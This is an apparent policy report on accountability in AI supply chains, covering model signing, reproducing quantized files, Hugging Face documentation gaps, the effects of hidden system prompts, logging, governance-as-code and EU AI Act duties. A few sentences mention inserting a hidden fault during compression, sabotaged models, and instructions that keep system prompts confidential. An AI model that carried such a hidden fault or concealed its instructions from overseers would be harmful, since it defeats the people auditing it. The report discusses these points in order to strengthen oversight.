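The inspector also cannot tell whether a signed statement is true. The developer might have trained on dataset 4f2a plus a million pirated books and mentioned only the dataset, and every hash would still match. To catch the omission, the inspector would have to repeat the training, which is very expensive and rarely produces an identical file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods cannot efficiently bind statements about training data cryptographically to the resulting model. Similarly, Google says model signing protects users only if nobody has compromised the computers that did the training.

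Even a false attestation has some value to the inspector, because it records which organisation made a specific claim and when, and the organisation can't easily deny having made it. This is close to what answerability requires, although the company signed it, not the engineer who knew the facts.

### Checking the last link by repeating it

Compression is the only step in this chain that an outsider would have the resources to repeat. Most people who run a model on their own computers use a *quantized* copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. A third party often makes this copy, and the developer's signature covers only the original. The third party can sign the copy, but that signature shows only who published it, so someone could add a hidden fault during compression and then sign the result.

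In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of compressed model files on Hugging Face for *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. Of these, 198 contained usable model files. They checked whether an outsider could use the published information to repeat the compression and get a bit-for-bit identical file. None of the 198 met this standard, because none recorded the build environment: the processor type, the compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) and its settings. For up to 148 of them, that record was the only thing missing.

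Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four collections. They reproduced one using only what the model cards disclosed. They reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor after adding two undisclosed details: the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding. With the compiler's usual settings, different processors round some numbers differently, so two people can end up with different files even if both are honest. Fixing one setting removed the difference in most of their tests, with almost no loss of quality.

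Their standard was strict. An outsider can also guess the environment, which works for at least three of the 198. The result is still encouraging, since publishers could close most of the gap by recording a few extra details. But repeating the compression can't detect a fault in the original model, because a sabotaged model that was compressed honestly will still give a perfect match.

### What developers actually record

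Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, which researches the origins of AI training data, were early to audit dataset licences. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), Longpre's team found that many datasets had no explicit licence documentation, and that some appeared on hosting sites under freer terms than their creators had intended.

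Later studies have measured records across most of Hugging Face. The table combines findings from Jewitt and colleagues, Chae and colleagues, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025).

| Models | What they have | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.86 million (2025) | A model card | 67% |
| All 1.92 million (August 2025) | A label naming the base model | 29.6% |
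| All 1.92 million (August 2025) | A label naming the training data | 7.1% |
| 500 most-downloaded (January 2026) | A model card | 99.6% |
| 500 most-downloaded (January 2026) | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| 500 most-downloaded (January 2026) | A policy on acceptable use | 21.2% |

These figures overstate the gaps somewhat. Some developers name their data in the text of the card rather than in the labels, and a model trained from scratch has no base model to name. Many of the 1.9 million models are experiments that nobody else uses. Even so, 7.1% is very low, and for most models an outsider cannot even start tracing the data from the labels.

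Records also get lost as models pass from one developer to the next. Laufer and colleagues reconstructed family trees that link each model to the one its developer adapted. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. On average, a parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of the derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated".

Licences can also change when a model is adapted. Among some 320,000 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it, 15% had different licences, and the derived model's terms were usually less strict. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, prohibits certain uses and requires developers to pass on a copy of the terms. Where a derived model carries a different licence, it is most often one of two that contain no such prohibitions. A hospital using such a model might read the freer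 licence and never learn that the original developer had prohibited the hospital's use.

Jewitt and colleagues traced licence documentation from datasets through models to finished applications. They looked at three popular licences that allow almost any reuse, provided that each copy includes the licence text and a copyright notice. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models under these licences had both, compared with 74.2% of the applications. A copyright notice is one of the simplest ways to trace an application back to its sources, but even when a model had both documents, its notice was kept in only 121 of 2,104 links to applications. The researchers searched for the exact wording of each notice, so they would have missed credit given in other words.

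A study described in *Learning From the Best* (2026) scored the documentation of Hugging Face models from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models did better than the 1,000 least-downloaded. Among the top 500, however, Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relation between downloads and the number of governance-related keywords in a model's card. Developers did differ, with Meta and Google tending to write more about safety and Alibaba's Qwen team less. Keywords are a crude measure, because a card can mention a risk without reporting any test of it. But the pattern suggests that customers are not pushing developers towards better records.

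Chae and colleagues also describe a "hidden heritage". Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or on another model's judgements of its answers. The new model may then inherit the older one's habits, including what it refuses to do, even though no file passed directly between them. Developers rarely disclose this training in any standard form, and a family tree of adapted models does not show it.

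### Models behind an online service

In the original triage case, the vendor has no copy of the model, so it has no file to hash. It sends each nurse's note to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and receives a proposed queue. In such cases, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group has authors enter the hash as "unknown". More general guidance from 2026 extends bills of materials to online services, although the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes that AI systems and cloud services may need additional elements.

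The developer may also replace the model, and the instructions given to it can change even if the model doesn't. A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that a company places before the user's input. The model developer can write one and the vendor can add its own. Each company sees only its own part, and the nurse usually sees neither. Asking the model may not reveal them, because some companies instruct it to keep its instructions confidential. If the tool started to rank older women lower, the vendor could not tell whether its own prompt, the developer's or the combination was responsible.

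Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested how much such instructions matter, using six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and 50 labels for groups of people, such as "socialist", "Christian" or "person with a chronic condition". In the first experiment, they told each model who its user was, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and asked it to describe each group. A separate program then scored how negative each answer was.

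For each group described, they took the most negative score across all types of user and subtracted the least negative. The average of this range over the 50 groups measures how much the model's descriptions depend on who is asking. For five of the six models, the average was higher when the information about the user was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and practically zero for GPT-4o mini. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as defenders of an unjust status quo when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message gave the same information.

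In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, including organ transplants and disaster relief. For five of the six models, naming the user's group in the system prompt changed the rankings more than naming it in the user's message. The exception this time was Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The comparison is imperfect because the system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity, as in "I am a socialist". Some of the difference may come from the extra instruction rather than from where the identity was stated. This matters less for accountability than for the theory of how models work, because in either case a sentence hidden from the user changed both the descriptions and the rankings. The models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold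 for current ones.

### Pinning, notices and logs

A customer of an online service can still keep some control through *version pinning*, which means asking for one fixed version of a model instead of the newest. Neumann and colleagues did this with four of their six models, whose names ended in a date, such as "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022". The other two, both from Google, had no date in their names, which makes it harder to repeat the experiment on exactly the same versions.

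A customer who pins a model has to trust that the supplier still uses the name for the same model, and pinning stops working when the supplier withdraws that version. A contract can also require a *change notice*, a warning sent early enough for the customer to test the replacement. For the triage tool, a useful notice would cover changes to the developer's system prompt and safety filters as well as to the model, since any of them could affect how the tool ranks patients.

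The vendor can look for unannounced changes by running the same test cases on the model at regular intervals. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, describe an advisory chatbot that looked up its answers in a collection of 84,000 documents. After three updates to the collection in six weeks, the chatbot's rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. Pinning the model version would not have prevented this, because the updates changed the documents and not the model. Such a test can show that something has changed, but not what changed or who changed it.

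The third measure is a log of each request. To reconstruct one decision of the triage tool, an inspector would need the nurse's note, the answer, the time, the model version, the vendor's system prompt, any documents the tool looked up, and the settings, including the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of words is. The company behind the advisory chatbot used a fairly high temperature and did not log it with each request, so two customers could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, and nobody could later find out why. Inspectors also have to trust the organisation that keeps the log. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, anyone holding a later hash can detect a change to an earlier entry.

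Stronger evidence would have to come from the supplier. Some processors can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, which Liu and Tsai mention as a separate way to link a model to its source, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker. The supplier could also issue a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical certificate that a computation ran correctly, without revealing the model. For a large model, making the certificate takes far more computing than producing the answer, so it suits an occasional disputed case better than every patient in an emergency department. Proofs of training are even less mature, because they have to cover the entire run and tie it to the data. Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular model gave the answer or came from particular data, and would not correct the contractor's bad labelling rule.

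### Governance as code

These records are of little use unless someone compares them with the rules. Paul and Nandy propose automating part of that comparison. Their "governance as code" translates the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used to judge creditworthiness, into 43 checks that a computer can run. Some checks run before a company releases a new version, some determine whether the release can go ahead, and others run while the system is in use. Each check either passes or fails, and the program stores the result with the article of the Act it relates to.

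One check compares the current hash of a chatbot's document collection with its hash at the last risk assessment. The check fails if the two differ and nobody has done a new assessment. This is easy to automate because the rule depends on a fact in the company's own records.

Other requirements need a human decision first. The Act calls for an "appropriate" level of robustness, meaning resistance to errors and attacks, but gives no number. Paul and Nandy calculate one as follows:

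*required pass rate = the higher of (minimum for the field) and (rate the provider claimed − permitted drop)*

Suppose a provider claimed that its system withstood 95% of test attacks, the permitted drop is 3 percentage points, and the minimum for the field is 85%. The system must then withstand at least 92%. If the provider had claimed only 80%, the system would still have to withstand 85%, so the provider could not get an easy target by claiming less. Someone still has to choose the minimum and the permitted drop, but the program stores both with their sources so that an auditor can dispute them.

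Checking for bias requires a similar decision. The checks send a system the same request many times, changing only details such as the customer's age or income. They then compare eight features of the answers, including how cautious the advice is and how often it contains figures. A system can pass and still be biased in ways these features don't capture.

Paul and Nandy tried the method on the advisory chatbot and on a program that writes marketing texts. Lawyers and engineers had found eight problems in the chatbot and four in the marketing program by hand, and the automated checks found all twelve. Checking the chatbot took 18 hours of work instead of 72, including 14 hours for people to review the failures. One problem, similar to one in the triage case, was that a third of the examples used to fine-tune the chatbot came from a contractor with no documented quality process.

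Two systems are too few to show that the method works in general, and agreement with a manual audit does not rule out problems that both the method and the audit missed. The saving in time is still plausible, since computers are good at collecting evidence.

Several requirements cannot be fully checked this way. Whether a system counts as high-risk is a legal judgement, and Paul and Nandy take the answer as given. They also leave out the duties to run a quality management system, go through the official conformity assessment and register the system, because these concern how an organisation works. A program can only partly check contracts between companies. It can confirm that the model developer has published the summary of training data that EU law requires, but not that the summary is accurate or that the contract divides responsibility sensibly.

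Foreseeing risks is even harder. A program can check that a company keeps a risk register and has updated it, but someone has to think of a risk before it can be listed. The chatbot's register listed 14 risks but omitted an ability that the model had gained through fine-tuning.

Human oversight is also only partly checkable. The chatbot gave 12,000 answers a day, and staff reviewed 50 of them. The program could calculate that 50 was too few to reliably detect a decline in quality. It could also confirm that a reviewer had opened each of the 50, but not that the reviewer had read them carefully.

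## The EU AI Act: how duties are divided between provider and deployer

Paul and Nandy's automated checks compare a company's records with the EU AI Act, but someone first has to work out which company must keep those records. Under the Act, that depends on what each company does with an AI system. A company can acquire a new set of duties by rebranding a system, altering it or putting it to another use.

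The EU adopted the Act in 2024. The Act bans a few practices and leaves most software almost untouched. Most of its duties concern *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. The triage tool would also be high-risk, because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes emergency patient triage.

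The Act places most duties on two roles. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. This definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*, also covers products given away free. A *deployer* is anyone who uses an AI system professionally. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the chain more finely, into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Act has no separate role for integrators, so a firm that builds someone else's model into a product and sells that product under its own name is the product's provider.

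### From the model to the workplace

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write two sets of documentation. Authorities can request one, and the other goes to companies that want to build on the model. The second set must explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for those companies to meet their own duties. It covers the permitted uses, the model's size and architecture, the format and maximum length of its inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. A provider can follow a code of practice to show that it complies. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence need not write either set, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a *systemic risk*.

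Every customer can get the same documentation. The triage vendor may learn from it that the developer trained mostly on web text, but not how well the model ranks emergency patients. The vendor has to find that out itself, as part of a much longer list of duties for the provider of a high-risk system.

| Article | What the system provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse |
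| 10 | Use relevant and representative data, and look for bias and gaps in it |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before the system goes on sale |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
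| 17 | Run a quality management system |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale |

Article 17 comes closest to what the Alan Turing Institute calls answerability. It requires providers to set out in writing, as part of their quality management system, who in the company, from management down, is responsible for each part of the work.

The provider of a hiring tool also checks for itself whether the tool complies with the Act, signs a declaration that it does, and enters the tool in an EU database. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems such as facial recognition can require an outside assessor. National authorities can demand the documentation afterwards. Bodies that enforce equality law can get it through those authorities, according to the amended text published by the Council of the EU (2026). A rejected applicant can't get the documentation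 but can ask the employer to explain what part the system played in the decision.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer, such as an employer or hospital, must follow the provider's instructions and, where it controls the input data, make sure they suit the system's purpose. It must monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and stop using the system if it appears dangerous. Employers must tell their workers before they introduce such a system, and deployers must also inform people subject to its decisions. The people who oversee the system need competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover most of what the Tempe operator's job required, but the article doesn't mention time, and a recruiter who has to approve 400 ranked applications in a morning can make little use of the authority to reject them.

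Both provider and deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that a provider who reaches a model through an online interface typically can't see the logs kept where the model runs. The triage vendor could therefore meet its logging duty and still lack the record that would explain a wrong answer.

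### Three ways to become the provider

Article 25 deals with companies whose role changes. In the consolidated version on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on all the provider's duties for a high-risk system if:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently;
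- it makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards; or
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A separate rule makes a manufacturer the provider of an AI safety component sold under its name as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

Rebranding is the easiest of these to recognise. A hospital group that sold the triage tool to other hospitals under its own logo would become the provider without changing the software. A change of purpose needs no technical work either. In an example from *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a company connects a general-purpose AI system to a recruiting tool and becomes the provider because it uses the system to rank applicants from their CVs.

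Substantial modification is harder to identify. The Act defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose assessed. Later changes are therefore judged against the original assessment. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer might apply the tool to all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist threshold through settings that the vendor supplied. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Each of these changes could alter the risks, and in each case it is unclear whether the change is substantial.

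Since the vendor writes the original assessment, it has some control over who will be responsible later. If it assesses a wide range of settings and job types, customers can make changes within that range without becoming providers, whereas a narrow assessment means they take on the provider's duties much sooner. Schnurr calls the choice of scope strategic. A vendor has a reason to keep the scope narrow, though a customer with good lawyers may refuse to buy a tool on those terms.

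General-purpose systems often have no original assessment to compare against. Suppose an employer gives all its staff a chat assistant, and the personnel department starts using it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. At some point the assistant acquires a hiring purpose, but Schnurr finds it unclear when. A low threshold would turn thousands of ordinary offices into providers of high-risk systems. AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision, make that point harder to identify, because an agent might carry out part of a hiring process without anyone having decided to use it for hiring.

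Article 25 also applies to one system at a time. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital links four systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a later one uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it had already declared, which makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives estimates on a scale that its vendor never tested, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification. The hospital would have to notice the combined effect, though it may know less about either system than the vendor that built it.

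### What the first provider still owes

When a company becomes the new provider of an AI system, it replaces the first provider for that system. The new provider is then responsible for the system but knows less about how it was built, so Article 25(2) requires the first provider to cooperate closely and supply the information, technical access and other help the new provider needs.

The original Act left those words unexplained. In July 2026 the EU amended the paragraph through the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. Where relevant, the first provider's help now includes:

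- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties;
- the system's known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The second item is the most valuable for accountability. A vendor that knows its tool ranks people with career breaks too low must now disclose this to a customer that becomes the provider, even if the customer doesn't know to ask. The word "known" leaves a gap, because a vendor that never tested for the problem has nothing to disclose.

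The first provider can refuse if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The old wording exempted such a provider from handing over the documentation, and the new wording also exempts it from cooperating. One sentence in the terms of use may be enough, since the paragraph does not require the provider to enforce it. The exception applies only to systems that were not high-risk to begin with. The vendor of a hiring tool can't use it against a customer that modifies the tool, because the tool was already high-risk when sold.

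Trade secrets and intellectual property remain protected. The article does not specify what happens when the information a new provider needs is a trade secret, and most disputes will probably arise over this.

The amendment also added breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) to the list of offences that carry fines. For most companies the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The list already covered providers, importers, distributors and deployers, but not a first provider that withheld its help. Such a company now has a financial reason to answer the request, at least once the article applies.

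### Written agreements with suppliers

A provider also depends on suppliers that were never the system's provider, such as the developer of the underlying model or a company that sells test data. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each such supplier to agree in writing on what information, access and assistance the supplier will give. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of things supplied. The duty does not cover free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

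The article requires the agreement to cover what the provider needs in order to comply, but doesn't list specific items. Schnurr derives a list from the provider's own duties. For risk management, the supplier could state the component's intended purpose, the risks it has found and the tests it has run. For data governance, it could describe the type and quality of the data and any checks for bias. Performance figures should cover variation between settings as well as the average. The triage vendor would want performance figures for older women.

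Schnurr proposes that suppliers publish harmless information once for everyone and share sensitive details privately with customers. Some details, such as unfixed security flaws, might be too sensitive even for private sharing and could go to a regulator or a trusted third party instead, though Article 25(4) provides no direct legal basis for doing this. Schnurr also wants suppliers to volunteer some information and provide the rest on request. Suppliers must announce updates unprompted because customers can't ask about a change they haven't heard of, but customers have to raise questions about their own particular uses.

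A larger difficulty is that the provider may not know its suppliers' suppliers. The triage vendor may buy model access from a cloud company and have no contract with the model's developer. If the hiring tool searches the web while it runs, it may use a service whose owner does not know that the tool is using it, and the provider could hardly make a written agreement with every such owner. Schnurr compares two arrangements. In the first, which the wording of Article 25(4) suggests, each supplier deals directly with the provider of the high-risk system. In the second, each company deals with its immediate neighbour and passes the information down the chain.

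Schnurr recommends passing the information down the chain, and would apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This is practical because those contracts already exist. But the developer behind the cloud company would then have no duty under Article 25(4) to the triage vendor, and the Act largely doesn't specify what the cloud company must obtain from the developer. If one contract doesn't require a piece of information, no company further down the chain receives it. This reading would therefore give the accountability horizon a legal basis. CERRE's members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave support or input to the project. Schnurr wrote independently of them, but large suppliers would benefit from the narrower reading.

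Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, as Article 25(2) lets first providers do. Sensibly, the exclusion would not protect a supplier with a direct contract for the system if its marketing or other conduct showed that it knew of and accepted the high-risk use.

The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. These would mainly help small vendors, which can't easily negotiate with a large model developer but could point to an official text. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives a reason not to expect too much from voluntary arrangements. Technology companies had codes of conduct for their metal suppliers, yet Brazilian police found evidence that illegally mined gold may have ended up in phones and tablets.

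### One hiring tool, three companies

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model. A software company obtains a copy, fine-tunes it on old job applications and sells the result as a tool for screening applicants. A retailer buys the tool for that purpose and later also uses it to choose which of its staff to promote.

Fine-tuning raises the question of whether the software company has made a new model. As Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains, a company can become a model provider if it uses at least a third as much computing as the original training did. Training takes roughly 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens) operations, where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

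*original training = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

*threshold = one third of this = 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations*

Fine-tuning all the weights once on 200,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each takes 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/25,000 of the threshold, so the software company doesn't become a model provider. If it did, its duties would cover only its own modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, so it would add its new data and methods to the developer's documentation.

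The threshold measures effort, which is a poor measure of the effect on applicants, because even a little fine-tuning on biased hiring decisions can do them a lot of harm. The Act addresses that risk at the next step, when the company sells the tool under its own name and becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The retailer starts as a deployer. In Schnurr's version of the case, it then feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the tool had not been trained or tested on, and adds a feature that analyses videos from candidates. Promotion decisions are also a high-risk use, but the vendor had assessed the tool only for recruitment. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The rule on changing a system's purpose doesn't apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk.

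The table shows the duties after each step, once the postponed rules apply.

| Step | Model developer | Software company | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer releases the model | Documents it and informs companies that build on it | None | None |
| Company fine-tunes the model | As before | No model provider duties; prepares to meet the system provider's | None |
| Company sells the hiring tool | As before, plus a written agreement with the company | Provider: Articles 9–17 and 72 | None |
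| Retailer screens applicants | As before | Provider; monitors the tool in use | Deployer: Article 26 |
| Retailer assesses staff for promotion | As before; duty to the retailer uncertain | Provider for other customers; must help the retailer | Provider and deployer of its changed version |

After the last step, the retailer has to write technical documentation for a model whose inner workings it has never seen. It can demand that the software company share its documents, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. It has a weaker claim against the model developer. Article 25(4) appears to cover any supplier whose model forms part of the system, but on Schnurr's reading the developer owes the retailer nothing, because the two have no contract. The retailer could avoid this by asking the software company to assess the tool for promotions before the retailer uses it that way.

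The Commission's AI Office supervises the model developer, while national authorities supervise the software company and the retailer. A national inspector who suspects the model caused a bad ranking may therefore have to rely on the AI Office to question the developer. If the same company had made both the model and the hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both, although the retailer would still answer to the national authority.

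### What applies on 6 December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III uses, including hiring, would have applied from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because the technical standards were late and several countries had not set up their authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports a vote of 423 to 57 for the amendment, with 174 abstentions. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

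| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first eight bans, and a duty to support staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, including Article 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, for example on chatbots; the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
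| 2 August 2027 | Article 53 for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

On 6 December 2026, the developer of a new model must therefore document it and inform the software company. The software company has no high-risk duties, and the retailer doesn't yet have to appoint overseers or keep logs under the Act. The amended duty to help a new provider doesn't apply yet either, because Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act (Chapter III, Section 3). The EU did not postpone the chapter containing the duty to monitor systems after sale, but that duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply before December 2027.

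In the meantime, the employer is still bound by discrimination and data protection law, and by the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces. That ban could cover the retailer's video feature if it were used to infer candidates' emotions.

Systems that reach the market before the new dates are also exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the amendment, one unit sold before the deadline covers later units of the same type and model. A vendor could sell its first hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for private employers have no such final date. The exemption gives vendors a reason to leave an old tool unchanged, even when an update would make it fairer.

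### Where the duties should lie

BSA, a software industry trade association, argues in its June 2026 position paper *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* that laws should match duties to roles, so that each company is responsible for what it knows and controls. A model developer can describe the design and training, and an integrator knows what it changed, but only the deployer sees the tool in use, receives the complaints and can judge whether human oversight works. A rule that made the developer responsible for every use would protect nobody and would require something the developer can't do.

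BSA compares this with privacy law, which separates companies that decide how to use personal data from those that process it on their behalf. The comparison is good, but it supports a broader conclusion than BSA draws. Under EU privacy law, a processor must sign a contract that obliges it to help its customer comply. Matching duties to roles works there partly because the processor must keep helping its customer after delivering the service.

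Brown makes the main argument for placing more of the burden upstream. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and the firms that build on them are often small. Some of those firms lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk they pass on to their customers. Brown wants regulators to require companies to pass information down the chain, and wants a way to report problems back up to whichever supplier can best fix them. His paper predates the final Act and concerns Britain, but EU law still has a gap in how problems are reported back up the chain. CERRE (2025) found that providers of models without systemic risk have no comparable duties to monitor their models after release, and that the Act doesn't require them and the companies downstream to share information about serious incidents. If the retailer discovers that the fault is in the model itself, the developer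 may have no duty under the Act to investigate.

BSA would answer that the developer still doesn't know how the retailer uses the model. That is a fair objection to making the developer liable for every hiring decision, but a weaker one to making it test a reported fault, since it needs only the report to do so. The developer is also the only company whose fix would reach every product built on the model.

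Deployers complain instead that Article 26 makes the retailer responsible for monitoring a system whose training, test results and underlying model it may know very little about. Brown makes the same point about companies and public bodies in Britain, which need information from their suppliers to meet their legal duties. In the Act's defence, Article 26 requires less than it seems to, because the deployer follows instructions that the provider must write and answers only for the input data and logs it controls.

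This is reasonable if the instructions are good, but they can contain only what the software company knows, and part of that depends on a model developer with its own trade secrets. Recruiters may also not understand them, a concern Widder and Nafus raised about documentation. The 2026 amendment lets deployers such as the retailer check for bias themselves by processing sensitive data, including ethnicity, under strict conditions, but it does not require them to check.

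Suppliers reply that more disclosure has drawbacks. Schnurr warns that if they find the duties vague or excessive, they may refuse to let anyone use their products in medicine or hiring, where good AI could be especially valuable. They might also receive many speculative requests, and he would let them decline any request for information that the provider doesn't need to meet a specific legal duty. That limit seems sound. The risk that suppliers will withdraw is a weaker reason to require little disclosure, because a hospital that can't find out how a model was tested has good reason not to use it on patients.

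The stronger argument is for leaving the deployer in charge of use while making the upstream duties harder to escape. A model developer that knowingly earns money from hiring tools should not be able to rely on a line in its terms of use to avoid these duties, and it should still have to disclose known faults when a contract is missing in the middle of the chain. Authorities can't test either point under Article 25 before December 2027. Companies are settling some of this sooner. Schnurr reports that downstream providers are already asking their suppliers for clarity about the high-risk duties, and a contract signed now may still be in force when those duties begin.

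## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: showing conformity to a code

The EU has postponed the duties for hiring tools, but the duties of model developers already apply. Article 53 of the AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model. Article 55 also requires the few providers whose models count as a systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. It leaves open how, so an inspector has little to compare a company's records with. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail.

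### Three chapters and their signatories

Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from companies and civil society, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Code has three chapters, which the Commission describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency chapter includes a form for the documentation that Article 53 requires, and the Copyright chapter covers a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

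The Act presumes that a model is in this advanced group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement printed with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to limit the duties to frontier models.

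The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company with no advanced model, and no plan to build one, may choose whether to sign the safety chapter, but the list doesn't show which of these companies did.

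### What a signature changes

Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies with the Act. It doesn't change the company's legal duties, because the Act binds every provider. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to prove compliance, so a signatory can do so by showing that it carried out the Code's measures. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Code has no penalties of its own, so any fine would be for breaking the Act.

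Providers that didn't sign have to show that they comply by other means, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a *gap analysis*, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code and explains the differences. Officials may therefore still judge Meta against the Code, even though it rejected it. The guidelines also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

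In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that the AI Office expected providers, by August 2026, to have checked which rules covered their models, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. The Office also expected them either to have signed the Code or to be complying with the three chapters in another way.

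### Who answers inside the company

Under the safety chapter, each signatory writes a *framework* describing how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, and a *Model Report* explaining why it considers a particular model's risks acceptable. Commitment 8 covers the people responsible for this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, explains how to interpret this commitment. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and turns the measure into a detailed checklist.

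Measure 8.1 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. A company is free to allocate them in its own way, but the Code presumes that it meets the measure if it follows this arrangement:

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
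| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Help with risk management and check it, including by assessing risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not in charge of research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

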